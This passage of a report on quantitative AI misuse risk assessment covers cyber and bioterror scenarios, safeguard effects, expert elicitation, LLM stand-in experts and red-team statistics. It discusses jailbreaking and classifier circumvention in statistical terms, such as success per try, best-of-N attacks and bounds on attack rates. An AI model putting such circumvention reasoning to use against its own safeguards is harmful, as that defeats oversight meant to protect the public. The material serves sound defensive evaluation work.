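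*P*(success) = *P*(*s*₁) × *P*(*s*₂ | *s*₁) × … × *P*(*sₙ* | *s*₁, …, *sₙ*₋₁),

where the bar means "given that". An attacker who has already completed five difficult steps is probably skilled and therefore more likely than average to complete the sixth.

In SaferAI's cyber models, Murray and colleagues ask experts to assume success only at the previous step. They argue that this makes no difference to the total, because the attack fails if any step fails. That is correct if nobody could complete the previous step without first completing all the steps before it. For example, a thief who has found the data inside a network must already have got in. But some steps do not depend on each other in this way. An attacker can write malicious software without having found a way to deliver it.

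The difference can be large. Suppose an attack has ten such steps. Half the attackers are skilled and complete each step 90 per cent of the time, and the other half complete each step 10 per cent of the time. Almost all the successes come from the skilled half, and the true chance of success is 17 per cent. The result of the multiplication depends on what the experts assume:

- If they ignore the earlier steps, they put every step at 50 per cent, and the product is 0.1 per cent.
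- If they assume success only at the previous step, they put every step after the first at 82 per cent, and the product is 8 per cent.
- If they assume success at all earlier steps, their estimates rise from 50 to 82 to 89 per cent and then level off near 90. The product is 17 per cent.

Both shortcuts make the attack look less likely than it is. The simplest remedy is to begin each question with "given that the attacker has completed everything so far". Another is to specify the attacker's skill in the scenario, since skill links the steps in this example. SaferAI partly does this by giving each scenario one level of attacker, and Murray and colleagues add that fixing the AI's capability accounts for some of the remaining dependence.

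### Where safeguards act

In the SaferAI cyber models, attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, either because they have bypassed the safeguards or because they use an altered version of a model anyone can download. The results therefore describe an unguarded model. To judge safeguards, a reviewer has to fill in the equation three times, for the baseline, the unguarded model and the guarded model. The table continues the invented data-theft example.

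| Factor | Baseline | Unguarded | Guarded | Safeguards that mainly act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 40 | 60 | 50 | Identity checks, restricted access |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 4 | 6 | 5 | Account bans, fast repair of known holes |
| Chance of success | 6% | 12% | 8% | Refusal training, classifiers, monitoring |
| Damage per success | $2m | $2.5m | $2m | Refusal training and classifiers, where they block help with enlarging an attack |
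| Yearly harm | $19m | $108m | $40m | |

The unguarded model at most doubles any one factor, but yearly harm rises more than fivefold. The safeguards prevent $68 million of the $89 million a year that the unguarded model would add, leaving an uplift of $21 million. The guarded model still doubles total yearly harm, but a red team that measured only the chance of success would find 8 per cent against a baseline of 6 and might report that the model adds a third to the risk.

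A reviewer should not expect safeguards to push a factor below its baseline. If identity checks turn away someone who then uses a rival's model, the estimate still includes that person, with the baseline chance of success.

Because attackers adapt, a safeguard may also change several factors at once. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not link the number of attackers to the chance of success. A reviewer who changes one factor should therefore ask whether the others would stay the same.

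The step at which a safeguard acts also matters, and developers gain most by protecting the steps that attackers cannot avoid. Suppose refusals stop the model from helping with deception, which lowers the chance that deception works from 30 per cent to 10. The chance that the whole attempt succeeds falls only from 12 per cent to about 8, because attackers can still use software flaws. If a safeguard instead cut the chance of finding the data by two-thirds, the total would also fall by two-thirds, to 4 per cent, because every attacker has to find the data.

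### A shorter formula

Some risk models are much coarser. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), whose formula Murray and colleagues quote, use only three terms:

*P*(harmful scenario) = *P*(capability exists) × *P*(capability misused | exists) × *P*(harm occurs | misused)

Each likelihood gets a broad band instead of an exact value, and severity gets a separate rating on a scale from marginal to globally catastrophic. The formula follows the chain rule, since each term is conditional on the one before it. A team could fill it in for dozens of scenarios in an afternoon.

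The three-term decomposition is less useful for comparing safeguards. Once tests have shown that a model has a dangerous capability, the first term is close to one, and the other two terms have to capture the effect of every safeguard. A reviewer could not tell whether a company had kept attackers out or made their attempts fail.

The formula also gives the probability that a harm happens at least once, but this is uninformative when the harm is common. In the data-theft example, criminals succeed about 43 times a year with the unguarded model and 20 times with the guarded one. The probability of at least one theft is almost 100 per cent in both cases, so the safeguards would appear to have no effect. This problem disappears for rare catastrophes, because the probability of at least one success is then nearly equal to the expected number of successes. With 20 attempts a year and a 1 in 10,000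 chance of success, both are about 0.002. The three-term formula is therefore best suited to screening possible catastrophes for the ones worth modelling in full.

### Choosing scenarios

Each full model covers one scenario, and there are too many scenarios to model them all. SaferAI defines each scenario by its attacker, target and method. Five levels of attacker, 16 sectors of critical infrastructure and seven methods give 560 combinations. In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues group similar targets, describe the methods in more detail and then apply four tests. They favour scenarios that have been common in the past. They drop unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, and any in which AI would make little difference. After they remove near-duplicates, nine scenarios remain.

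Four of the nine form two pairs that differ only in the size of the target. One pair covers ransomware attacks on small and large companies, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The other covers sabotage of small and large facilities. Comparing the two in each pair shows whether AI lets the same attackers take on better-defended victims.

Favouring common scenarios makes sense for cybercrime, where past attacks are plentiful. It works less well for harms that have never happened, and Murray and colleagues concede that their approach may miss new combinations of attacker, target and method. They consider this acceptable for forecasts of about a year. A company that expects its model to remain available for longer should include some unprecedented scenarios.

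Nine scenarios also do not cover the total risk. Murray and colleagues suggest working out how each modelled scenario relates to the broader category it represents and scaling the risk threshold to match. If a company would accept $100 million a year in added cybercrime, and a scenario accounts for about a tenth of such crime, the threshold for that scenario would be about $10 million a year. The share must also be estimated, and an error in it matters as much as an error in any of the four factors.

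### How finely to split a step

Murray and colleagues give three reasons to split a scenario into small steps. Experts can answer a narrow question more easily than one that involves weighing several things at once. Small steps also show which part of an attack holds attackers back, and a reviewer can match them to specific tests of what the model can do.

But splitting also loses information. An expert who estimates how often a state's hackers break into a network draws on everything they know about past break-ins, including methods they could not list. If the question covers only two named methods, the estimate leaves out the others. Experts may also imagine different attacks when they answer narrow questions, so their combined answers may not describe any attack that could really happen. Splitting also takes more time, and experts can need up to a month of part-time work for a single model.

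The two SaferAI papers give rules for deciding when to stop:

- Keep splitting until an expert can estimate each step and the model covers every way in which AI could help.
- Leave out steps that an attacker could skip.
- Leave out a step if its failure already counts somewhere else.
- Avoid steps where different outcomes would send the attacker down different paths.
- Do not split a step that nearly always succeeds.
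- Do not split a step when people know more about how often it succeeds than about how attackers do it.

The second and third rules help experts avoid underestimating an attack's chance of success. Ten necessary steps with a 90 per cent chance each give a 35 per cent chance overall. Adding three more steps at 90 per cent each would lower the estimate to 25 per cent, but if attackers could skip those steps, the real risk would be unchanged. Counting the same difficulty twice also makes the estimate too low. In some of the cyber models, Murray and colleagues give the attacker's preparation a 100 per cent chance of success, because people who fail to prepare never start an attempt and the number of attempts already reflects this. In a safeguard review, the difficulty most likely to be counted twice is the jailbreak. If the chain has a step for getting past the safeguards, experts must estimate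 the later steps on the assumption that the attacker has the model's help.

Because of the last rule, SaferAI describes attacks by the most capable states only in broad steps. Those states' methods vary widely and are often unknown, so a detailed breakdown would be speculation.

Murray and colleagues also tested whether an expert could judge steps of this size. They asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities, after secretly changing three of them and the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. The test involved only one expert, in a field with plenty of data, but it takes few resources, and a company could repeat it with its own experts on harms that have no past data.

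A reviewer can also add what risk analysts call a leak term, which is the chance of success by a route that nobody has listed. It does for a single step what Kaplan and Garrick's "other" line does for the whole list. In the data-theft example, deception and software flaws gave a 44 per cent chance of getting in. Suppose an expert who knows the record of past break-ins puts the overall chance at 50 per cent. Adding a third route called "anything else", with an 11 per cent chance, makes the two figures agree. Murray and colleagues set the leak term to zero for simplicity, though they acknowledge that they have not included every route to success. If the listed routes are estimated correctly and fail independently, setting the term to zero can make the estimate for an OR step too low but not too high.

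## Wording questions so that experts estimate the same thing

Each component in the chain has to be worded as a question that every expert reads the same way. Otherwise, averaging their answers mixes estimates of different quantities.

Estimates can differ greatly depending on how experts define "attempt". While building SaferAI's ransomware model, Murray and colleagues found a published count of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. They estimated that about 3,000 people carried out such attacks, which would mean 160,000 attempts each, or roughly 500 a day. The count probably included every phishing email or automated scan. For their model, they counted an attempt only when a criminal group tried to exploit a flaw in a particular company's system, and estimated that a ten-person group makes about 200 a year. By the published count, the same group would make 1.6 million. A reviewer who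 took the number of attempts from one definition and the success rate from the other could be wrong by a factor of 8,000.

### What a question has to state

"Could criminals use this model to steal company data?" has no single answer. To make it estimable, the reviewer has to add six things:

- The attacker's type and resources. SaferAI's ransomware scenario specifies a group of about ten people with roughly $1 million, and it counts the group as one attacker. An expert who counted individuals would give a number ten times too high.
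- The time window, such as the twelve months after release.
- The state of the safeguards. The question should say whether they are on, and whether the company keeps banning accounts and fixing holes during the period.
- The other tools the attacker has, including rival AI models. Without this, one expert may compare the model with a search engine and another with its closest competitor.
- The unit, and whether the answer is an average. If nine thefts cost $100,000 each and a tenth costs $10 million, the most common loss is $100,000 but the average is about $1.1 million. The four-factor equation needs the average.
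- The event that would settle the answer, such as customer records leaving the company's network.

Decision analysts check a question's wording with the clairvoyant test. The question passes if someone who knew every fact about the future could answer it without asking what it means.

Even carefully worded questions can leave experts estimating different things. In a pilot study, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group was to succeed in creating malicious software with an AI model's help. They asked this five times, each time naming a different task as the hardest one the model could solve. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them, and these times ranged from seven minutes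 to five and a half hours. The researchers told the experts that the group would succeed 25 per cent of the time without AI, and to assume that it had already got into the company by deceiving an employee and had full access to the model.

Seven experts answered every question. They put the chance of success at 30 to 35 per cent with the models of early 2025, and at 40 to 65 per cent with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. But the researchers had to exclude the answers of two experts who had misread the question. The wording may also have affected others, because it asked about creating the software, whereas the step in the risk model was developing and deploying it. An expert who took the question literally would leave out the difficulty of deployment and give too high a number.

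Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, found another gap when they put SaferAI's later ransomware questions to panels of language models. One question asked for the average ransom from a successful attack. The briefing said that 30 per cent of victims pay, and that those who do pay $550,000 on average. If an attack counts as successful once the criminals have locked the victim's files, the average ransom is 30 per cent of $550,000, or $165,000. If it counts as successful only when the victim pays, the average is $550,000. SaferAI's human experts gave the larger amount, as intended, but in each of two model panels, four of the five members first estimated $165,000. Using that figure would have counted the 30 per cent twice, because the risk model already had a separate step for payment. Once Lorenz and Fritz stated that the amount was conditional on payment, every panel member's first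 estimate was within 6 per cent of $550,000.

### Six questions rewritten

The table rewrites six vague questions for the data-theft example. To keep them short, the reviewer states the shared scenario once, at the top of the form:

*The attackers are groups of about ten criminals with up to $1 million each. The period is the twelve months after release. The safeguards are those in place at release, and the company goes on banning accounts and fixing holes. Attackers can also use any other tool or AI model that was available on release day. An attempt begins when a group first tries to enter one particular company's network. It succeeds if records on at least 10,000 people leave that network.*

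| Vague question | Estimable question | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Will many criminals misuse it? | How many attempts will these groups begin during the period, with or without the model? | Attempts |
| Could they pull it off? | Out of 1,000 attempts by groups that can use the guarded model, how many will succeed? | Attacker success |
| Are the classifiers robust? | How many working hours will the median group need before the guarded model completes eight of ten set tasks as well as the unguarded model does? | Circumvention time |
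| Does the company fix holes quickly? | How many days will pass between a group's first use of a universal jailbreak and the day it stops working? | Circumvention time |
| Is it still dangerous with the safeguards on? | Out of 1,000 attempts, how many more will succeed if groups can use the guarded model than if the company never releases it? | Remaining uplift |
| How bad could it get? | What will the average successful theft cost the company within a year, in 2026 dollars, including ransom and recovery but not any fall in its share price? | Severity |

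The question about classifiers asks for the median because some groups may never get past them, which would leave the average undefined. If more than half never do, the median is "never", and the form should allow that answer.

Nobody can observe the answer to the uplift question, because the company either releases the model or does not. Such a question should still describe a trial that would answer it if someone could run one, so that experts at least imagine the same trial.

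### The IDEA protocol

Both SaferAI studies used IDEA, a procedure for collecting expert estimates. It adapts the Delphi method, which the research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s and in which experts answer privately, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. Murray and colleagues describe its four stages in their method paper:

1. Investigate: each expert studies the scenario and the evidence, answers alone, and writes down a reason for each estimate.
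2. Discuss: a facilitator shows the group its first answers and leads a discussion of the largest disagreements.
3. Estimate: each expert answers again, and may keep the original answer.
4. Aggregate: the organisers combine the second answers mathematically.

The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, so the experts do not have to agree at the end.

For each question, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and a confidence between 50 and 100 per cent that the true value lies in the range. An expert estimating the number of successes in 1,000 attempts might give a range of 20 to 200, a best guess of 80, and a confidence of 70 per cent. SaferAI uses this format because it is supposed to reduce overconfidence. Since experts choose their own confidence levels, the reviewer has to convert the ranges to a common level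 before comparing them.

The form also has to specify what the range describes. In SaferAI's studies, it expresses the expert's uncertainty about the average, not the variation between attacks. An expert who is certain that 8 per cent of attempts succeed should therefore give a narrow range, even if they know that some companies are far easier to rob than others.

Discussion can miss a misreading or even spread it. The pilot study allowed five minutes of discussion per task, and the researchers confirmed the two misreadings only after the workshop. In the ransom example, one member of the panel running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 started from the intended $550,000 and estimated $575,000. After a summary described one estimate as notably higher than the rest, it cut its answer to $275,000. A facilitator can guard against this by asking everyone to restate the question in their own words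 before anyone sees the estimates.

### The SaferAI panel

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the full ransomware model, and nine took part. The model covered attacks on companies with 75 to 250 employees. The experts estimated ten factors: the number of criminal groups, the number of attempts each group makes per year, six probabilities of success at different steps, the ransom, and the cost of recovery.

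The experts estimated each factor at five levels of AI capability, so each expert made 50 estimates per round. As in the pilot, a benchmark task defined each level, but the wording was more precise. The experts had to assume that the AI solves the named task more than nine times in ten, solves easier ones too, and usually fails at harder ones. They answered alone, met in an online workshop led by forecasters with strong track records, and then answered every question again.

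The experts disagreed much more about counts and damages than about probabilities, and only the disagreement about counts and damages grew as the assumed AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues point out that this is partly arithmetic, because a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent. A step that already succeeds half the time can at most double its success rate, but the number of attackers has no such limit. The disagreement still matters, because an error in a count changes the total by the same proportion. At the highest capability level, the median expert expected the number of groups to rise from 10 to 30 and the attempts per group from 200 to 400, which together would mean six times as many attacks.

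Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group average, as they should if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range averaged 0.38, but varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. A narrow range therefore does not mean the same thing from every expert.

Two sets of answers looked odd. One expert's estimate was a third of the stated baseline, which suggests the expert overlooked it. Another gave identical answers at all five levels for one factor, which could be carelessness or a considered view. In the workshop, some experts argued that the main barrier to joining the ransomware business is not technical, since one leading gang demanded a deposit of one bitcoin from new partners. Someone who believes this could reasonably expect the same number of attackers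 however capable the AI becomes. The form should flag both patterns automatically, and the reviewer should ask the expert for the reason before correcting or discarding an answer.

In a test separate from this panel, SaferAI asked an expert to review figures that included three falsified probabilities. The log published in the method paper by Murray and colleagues suggests a weaker result than the reviewer detecting all three. The researchers had warned the reviewer that some figures might be false. They had raised one probability from 50 to 85 per cent, and the reviewer suggested 60. They had raised another from 70 to 90, and the reviewer said only that the estimates felt "a little high". The reviewer objected most clearly to a figure they had cut from 90 to 25. The log covers only the altered steps, so it does not show whether the reviewer also objected to genuine ones. A company that repeats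 the test should not warn the reviewer, and should count objections to genuine figures.

### Language models as stand-in experts

SaferAI had human estimates for only one of its nine scenarios, the ransomware one. For the others, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five different security specialists. On the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 per cent away. Its estimates of counts and damages were up to 70 per cent lower than the human ones.

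If estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were each 70 per cent too low, their product would be too low by a factor of about 37. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes ten or more times the model's. The model's estimate was also sometimes lower for a more capable AI than for a less capable one, which makes no sense if the more capable AI can do everything the other can.

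Lorenz and Fritz ran the same scenario with two other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. They too found close agreement on probabilities and large gaps on counts, but the gaps did not all go the same way. These were the median answers at the highest capability level:

| Factor | Baseline | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
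| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

A reviewer cannot correct a model's counts by multiplying them by a fixed amount. Giving one model several personas also doesn't make it a varied panel. In the first round, two personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, and the same persona on two models differed by 4.8. After discussion, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, while the gap between models was still 4.4. Anyone who uses models as stand-ins for experts should use several and treat their disagreement as a minimum for the uncertainty.

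Agreement between the models and human experts does not prove that either is right, so Lorenz and Fritz also tested the models on known quantities. For three hacking benchmarks, they asked the models to predict each AI agent's success rate from the other agents' results. The two models' average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points. That is good evidence that they can use a detailed briefing, but predicting one score from similar scores is much easier than predicting what criminals will do. The models' ranges were also too narrow to rely on, containing the true value between 39 and 80 per cent of the time, depending on the model and benchmark.

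The human experts in the pilot study were not a very consistent standard either. Their two discussion groups differed by 16.6 points on average, while GPT-5.1 differed from one of the groups by only 5 points.

Language models are more clearly useful for testing the questions. Lorenz and Fritz spent about $11 running the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Claude Opus 4.1, and each run took 11 minutes. A reviewer can afford to test every draft this way and look for signs that the models understood a question in different ways. The reviewer has to read the models' reasoning as well as their final explanations, because the Opus panel's explanations in the ransom example left out the calculation that led to $165,000.

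### Which questions to drop

Each member of a panel like SaferAI's has to give 50 four-part estimates a round, or 200 numbers, plus 50 written reasons. Lorenz and Fritz found that the human experts had left 13 per cent of the reasons blank. Without a written reason, a reviewer cannot check whether the expert misread the question.

SaferAI's ransomware model has sixteen factors, but Murray and colleagues did not ask experts about any step that succeeds at least 85 per cent of the time without AI. This removed six factors and saved each expert 30 estimates a round. Omitting one such step has little effect, because raising its chance of success from 85 per cent to 100 would make the whole attack only 1.18 times as likely to succeed, but the effects of several omissions multiply. Two of the dropped steps had a baseline of 100 per cent, two had 90 and two had 85, so an attacker without AI would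 get through all six about 59 per cent of the time. If AI made all six certain to succeed, attacks would succeed 1.7 times as often, and the model would not include this increase. The reviewer should multiply the baselines of all the dropped steps together and restore some of the steps if the product is much below one.

A safeguard review can further reduce the number of estimates by dropping capability levels. SaferAI needed five because it wanted to forecast the effect of future models. A release decision concerns one model, so experts need to consider only the baseline, the unguarded model and the guarded model. If the baseline comes from records, ten factors require 20 estimates instead of 50. The reviewer can also leave out of the expert questions any factor that a red team can measure, or that could not change the decision even at its highest or lowest plausible value.

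The counts and damages should be the last estimates taken away from the human panel, since experts disagree about them most and language models are least reliable on them. In the ransomware model, that leaves the full panel with four factors and eight estimates. Several language models could draft the twelve probability estimates for one or two human experts to check. So far, the evidence for this division of labour comes from cybercrime, where the models had detailed baselines. Biological attacks have few past cases to supply a baseline, so the human panel should estimate those probabilities as well.

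## Estimating how many attackers try and how many succeed

Expected harm depends on how many attempts attackers make and what share of those attempts succeed. Red teams can provide evidence about success, but no test can show how many people will try. To interpret a success rate, a reviewer needs to know what it is a rate of.

### Four success rates

People use "success rate" for four different quantities. If success means, for example, getting a model to give help it should refuse, the rate per try is the chance that one prompt works. The rate per attempt is the chance that a sustained effort, which may include thousands of prompts, works. The rate per attacker is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once, which can be higher because they may make several attempts. The rate across a population is the chance that at least one attacker succeeds.

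If every try has the same chance *p* of working and the tries are independent, an attacker fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

The same formula converts each rate into the next. In this hypothetical example, one prompt in 10,000 works, each attempt uses 100 prompts, and 1,000 attackers each make three attempts.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
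|---|---|---|
| Per try | Measured | 0.01% |
| Per attempt | 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ | 1% |
| Per attacker | 1 − 0.99³ | 3% |
| Across the population | 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰⁰ | Almost 100%, with about 30 successful attackers |

All four results describe the same safeguards, and a developer could truthfully report that they block 99.99 per cent of harmful prompts. Getting help is only one step of an attack, so to find the attacker success probability, the reviewer still has to multiply the rate per attempt by the chances of completing the remaining steps.

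The formula can be badly wrong when attackers differ. Suppose one try in a hundred works on average. If every attacker has the same 1 per cent chance on each independent try, 63 per cent of them succeed within 100 tries. If instead one attacker in a hundred always succeeds and the rest never do, only 1 per cent succeed, however long they keep trying. The average is the same in both cases, so a red team should report results for each tester and each task, not just the average.

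For a given average chance of success per try, differences between attackers can only lower the share who succeed after many tries. But if attackers learn from each failure, their chance of success rises, and a formula with a fixed *p* underestimates the share who succeed.

Success rates vary between questions as well as between attackers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five freely downloadable models without jailbreaks. When they took one reply per question, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of the questions harmfully. When they took 10,000 replies per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent. If every reply to every question had carried the same 1.6 per cent risk, all 313 questions would have received a harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose only from 1 to 27 per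 cent. Harmless changes of wording could also shift a question's risk by several orders of magnitude, so a result for one phrasing is a poor guide to the risk of another.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this variation into a forecast. They assumed that the chance of success per try varies between questions according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. If *Sₙ* is the share of questions on which an attacker succeeds within *n* tries, the share within a larger number *N* is approximately

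1 − (1 − *Sₙ*)(*n*/*N*)^α,

where a small α means that many questions almost never yield. Suppose that 40 per cent of questions yield within 100 tries and α is 0.4. The formula predicts 76 per cent within 1,000 tries, whereas treating all questions as equally hard would predict 99 per cent. In their tests, Feng and colleagues predicted results at 1,000 tries from 100 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that a method of attack that was weaker on the first try could overtake a stronger one by the fifteenth. A developer who ranks threats by their first-try success may therefore protect against the wrong one.

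### When every tester fails

If a red team makes *n* attempts and all of them fail, the success rate may still be above zero. To find the highest rate that remains plausible, the reviewer sets the chance of *n* failures in a row to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Three hundred failures therefore put the rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. For small samples the exact solution, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), is better. It gives 14 per cent for 20 failures, where the shortcut gives 15.

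The bound applies only to the unit the team counted. Zero successes in 3,000 tries puts the rate per try below 0.1 per cent, but an attacker who makes 1,000 tries at that rate would succeed 63 per cent of the time. To show directly that fewer than one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, a developer would need 30,000 sustained attempts, all of them failures. No red team is large enough to make that many, so it makes sense to split a rare success into steps that are common enough to test.

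The bound fails in several situations:

- The tries are not independent. Twenty testers who each fail 1,000 times produce 20,000 failures and an apparent bound of 0.015 per cent. But if one attacker in a hundred always succeeds, a team of 20 has an 82 per cent chance of including nobody like that, and the true average is 67 times the bound. The safe course is to count 20 testers, which gives a bound of 14 per cent.
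- The testers are less skilled, less patient or less motivated than the attackers.
- Conditions change after the test, for example because someone publishes a universal jailbreak.
- The graders miss some successes. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

A reviewer should also never multiply by an observed zero, because that makes the whole risk estimate zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) raises a similar problem with statistical methods that sometimes return exactly zero for a rare event. It proposes scoring them with a measure that stays finite in that case and can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. Underestimates are usually worse for safeguards because they can hide a real failure, while overestimates mostly waste auditors' time.

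### From test samples to deployment

A company can test thousands of queries before release, but its users will send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to extrapolate part of the way from test results to that scale. They measured how likely each test query was to produce a harmful reply, even if the model had never given one. Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and the highest probability grows predictably as the number of queries rises. If *Q*(*n*) is the probability of a harmful reply that only one query in *n* exceeds, −log(−log *Q*(*n*)) rises roughly linearly with log *n*. They fitted that line to the ten riskiest test queries and extended it to larger values of *n*.

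They then calculated the chance that *n* queries, with one reply each, produce at least one harmful reply:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *pₙ*).

A million queries with a one-in-a-million chance each come to 63 per cent, although no single query looks dangerous.

Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest query among 90,000, and came within a factor of ten of the truth in 86 per cent of misuse cases. Their forecasts of the overall chance, made from 1,000 queries, were less accurate. They were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for a simpler statistical method. These forecasts are accurate enough to warn a developer that a failure will probably appear after release, but not to distinguish a risk slightly below a threshold from one slightly above it.

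The forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, and relied on the assumption that later queries resemble the tested ones. Attackers who adapt break that assumption, so the forecasts are better suited to predicting failures that ordinary users stumble on than failures that people search for.

Later work mostly tries to measure rare replies with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues sampled from a deliberately less safe version of each model, then reweighted the results to match the original. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's deployment simulations lose resolution for sufficiently rare events, and instead estimates the probability of a rare event through stages of increasing severity. If one in ten of the remaining replies advances at each of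 four stages, the chain rule gives a probability of one in 10,000, and the tester never has to measure anything rarer than one in ten. Like the other methods, this one estimates only how often a model misbehaves, so a reviewer still needs the number of attackers and their chances at every later step.

### A model of lone attackers and epidemics

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a GovAI report, estimates the chance that a lone attacker, or a group of up to five, releases a virus that kills more than 10,000 people. The estimate covers every step from the population of potential attackers to the harm caused. It first divides the world's potential attackers by education, because training affects both how capable they are and how many there are.

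Righetti compares today's risk with a scenario in which an AI model without safeguards passes two tests. In a trial, the model raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus in a laboratory by 10 percentage points. It also helps them write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory.

The table gives Righetti's central estimates. An arrow shows a change from today to the AI scenario. The two rows marked "calculated" are products of the rounded figures above them.

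| Parameter | Laboratory-biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Share of those whom other obstacles would not stop | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Capable people (calculated) | 20,000 → 39,000 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 26,000 → 520,000 |
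| Attempts per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Releases per century (calculated) | 0.6 → 1.2 | 0.2 → 3.4 | 0.03 → 1.0 |

Righetti estimates that each release has a 20 per cent chance of causing an epidemic, with a range of 10 to 40 per cent. A sixth parameter converts epidemics into deaths.

Righetti's own totals come from simulations that draw each parameter from a range, so they differ slightly from the result of multiplying the central estimates. The number of capable people rises from 89,000 (90 per cent interval 23,000 to 405,000) to 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million). The yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15 per cent (0.02 to 1.4) to 1.05 per cent (0.15 to 12.75).

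In the AI scenario, the number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk grows only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try. In the table, PhDs account for about three-quarters of releases today, while graduates account for three-fifths in the AI scenario. Safeguards that keep novices from getting expert help would therefore remove most of the added risk, even if they did not hinder experts.

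The two intervals for the yearly chance overlap, but much of the uncertainty, such as whether a released virus would spread, affects both estimates equally, so the overlap does not mean that AI might make no difference. To estimate the model's effect, a reviewer should calculate the ratio or difference between the two chances within each simulation run and report its range.

The third row of Righetti's summary tables is almost certainly mislabeled, which shows why reviewers should recalculate a model's totals. The label describes the figures as the share who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped". If that were correct, the rounded inputs would give about 230,000 capable people today and 3.1 million in the AI scenario. If the figures are the share who get through, the totals are about 98,000 and 1.1 million, much closer to the published ones. A more detailed table in the report also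 labels the figures a success rate, and Righetti expects PhDs to do better than novices at this stage.

Reversing the parameter lowers the estimate for PhDs and raises it for everyone else, so today's yearly chance hardly changes, going from 0.15 to 0.17 per cent. Checking only that figure would not have revealed the mistake. The report also gives three different values for the two less-trained groups, 26, 33 and 50 per cent. Using 50 instead of 26 would nearly double the number of capable people in the AI scenario.

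Righetti sensibly accounts for dependence in the same parameter, setting it higher than the rate for an average novice because it applies only to people who have already succeeded in the laboratory. In the AI scenario, the AI helps with planning but also gets less able people through the laboratory stage. Righetti assumes that these effects roughly cancel, so the parameter stays the same.

### Why attempt rates are the weakest input

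Righetti says the evidence is weakest on two questions, the attempt rate and which viruses would spread. Population figures come from education and income statistics, and laboratory trials can measure ability, but Righetti had to combine several indirect comparisons to estimate intent.

| Evidence | Attempts per million people per year |
|---|---|
| Past cases of people who might have sought an epidemic weapon | About 0.01 |
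| Comparison with other violence, such as plots against US presidents | About 0.1 |
| Extreme beliefs, multiplied by the share of believers who act | At least 0.00002 to 0.01 |
| Survey of experts and forecasters, for science graduates | At most 0.01 to 100 |
| Righetti's estimate for science graduates | 0.03 (0.003 to 0.3) |

Righetti treats the survey as an upper bound because some answers looked unreasonably high and respondents may have misread the question. Even the final estimate has a hundredfold range, which carries over in full to the graduates' share of the risk.

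Public records undercount attempts, since police may not publicise the plots they foil and abandoned plots may go unnoticed. The United States has had about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti that the number of people who intend to use it exceeds ten a year. Attempts also come in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen during the 2010s, so an average over several decades may not match any single year.

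A reviewer can still check whether an attempt rate is plausible by multiplying it by the population before factoring in the chance of success. Righetti's figures give about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide, nearly all by people who would fail. That would make about 85 attempts from 1993 to 2024. A database that Righetti consulted lists 13 cases in that period of people pursuing biological agents, not all of them suited to causing an epidemic. Either the public record misses most attempts, or the rates are too high. An intelligence agency might know which, and a company that cannot see classified records could ask one whether 85 is believable.

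These estimates also depend on what counts as an attempt. Righetti counts anyone who puts in at least a month of effort, and estimates that only about a third of them would continue for three months and 8 per cent for a year. An expert who counts only people who persist for a year should give a much lower attempt rate and a much higher success rate. As with the ransomware counts, combining an attempt rate based on one definition with a success rate based on the other could make the risk estimate more than ten times too high or too low.

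### When success attracts attempts

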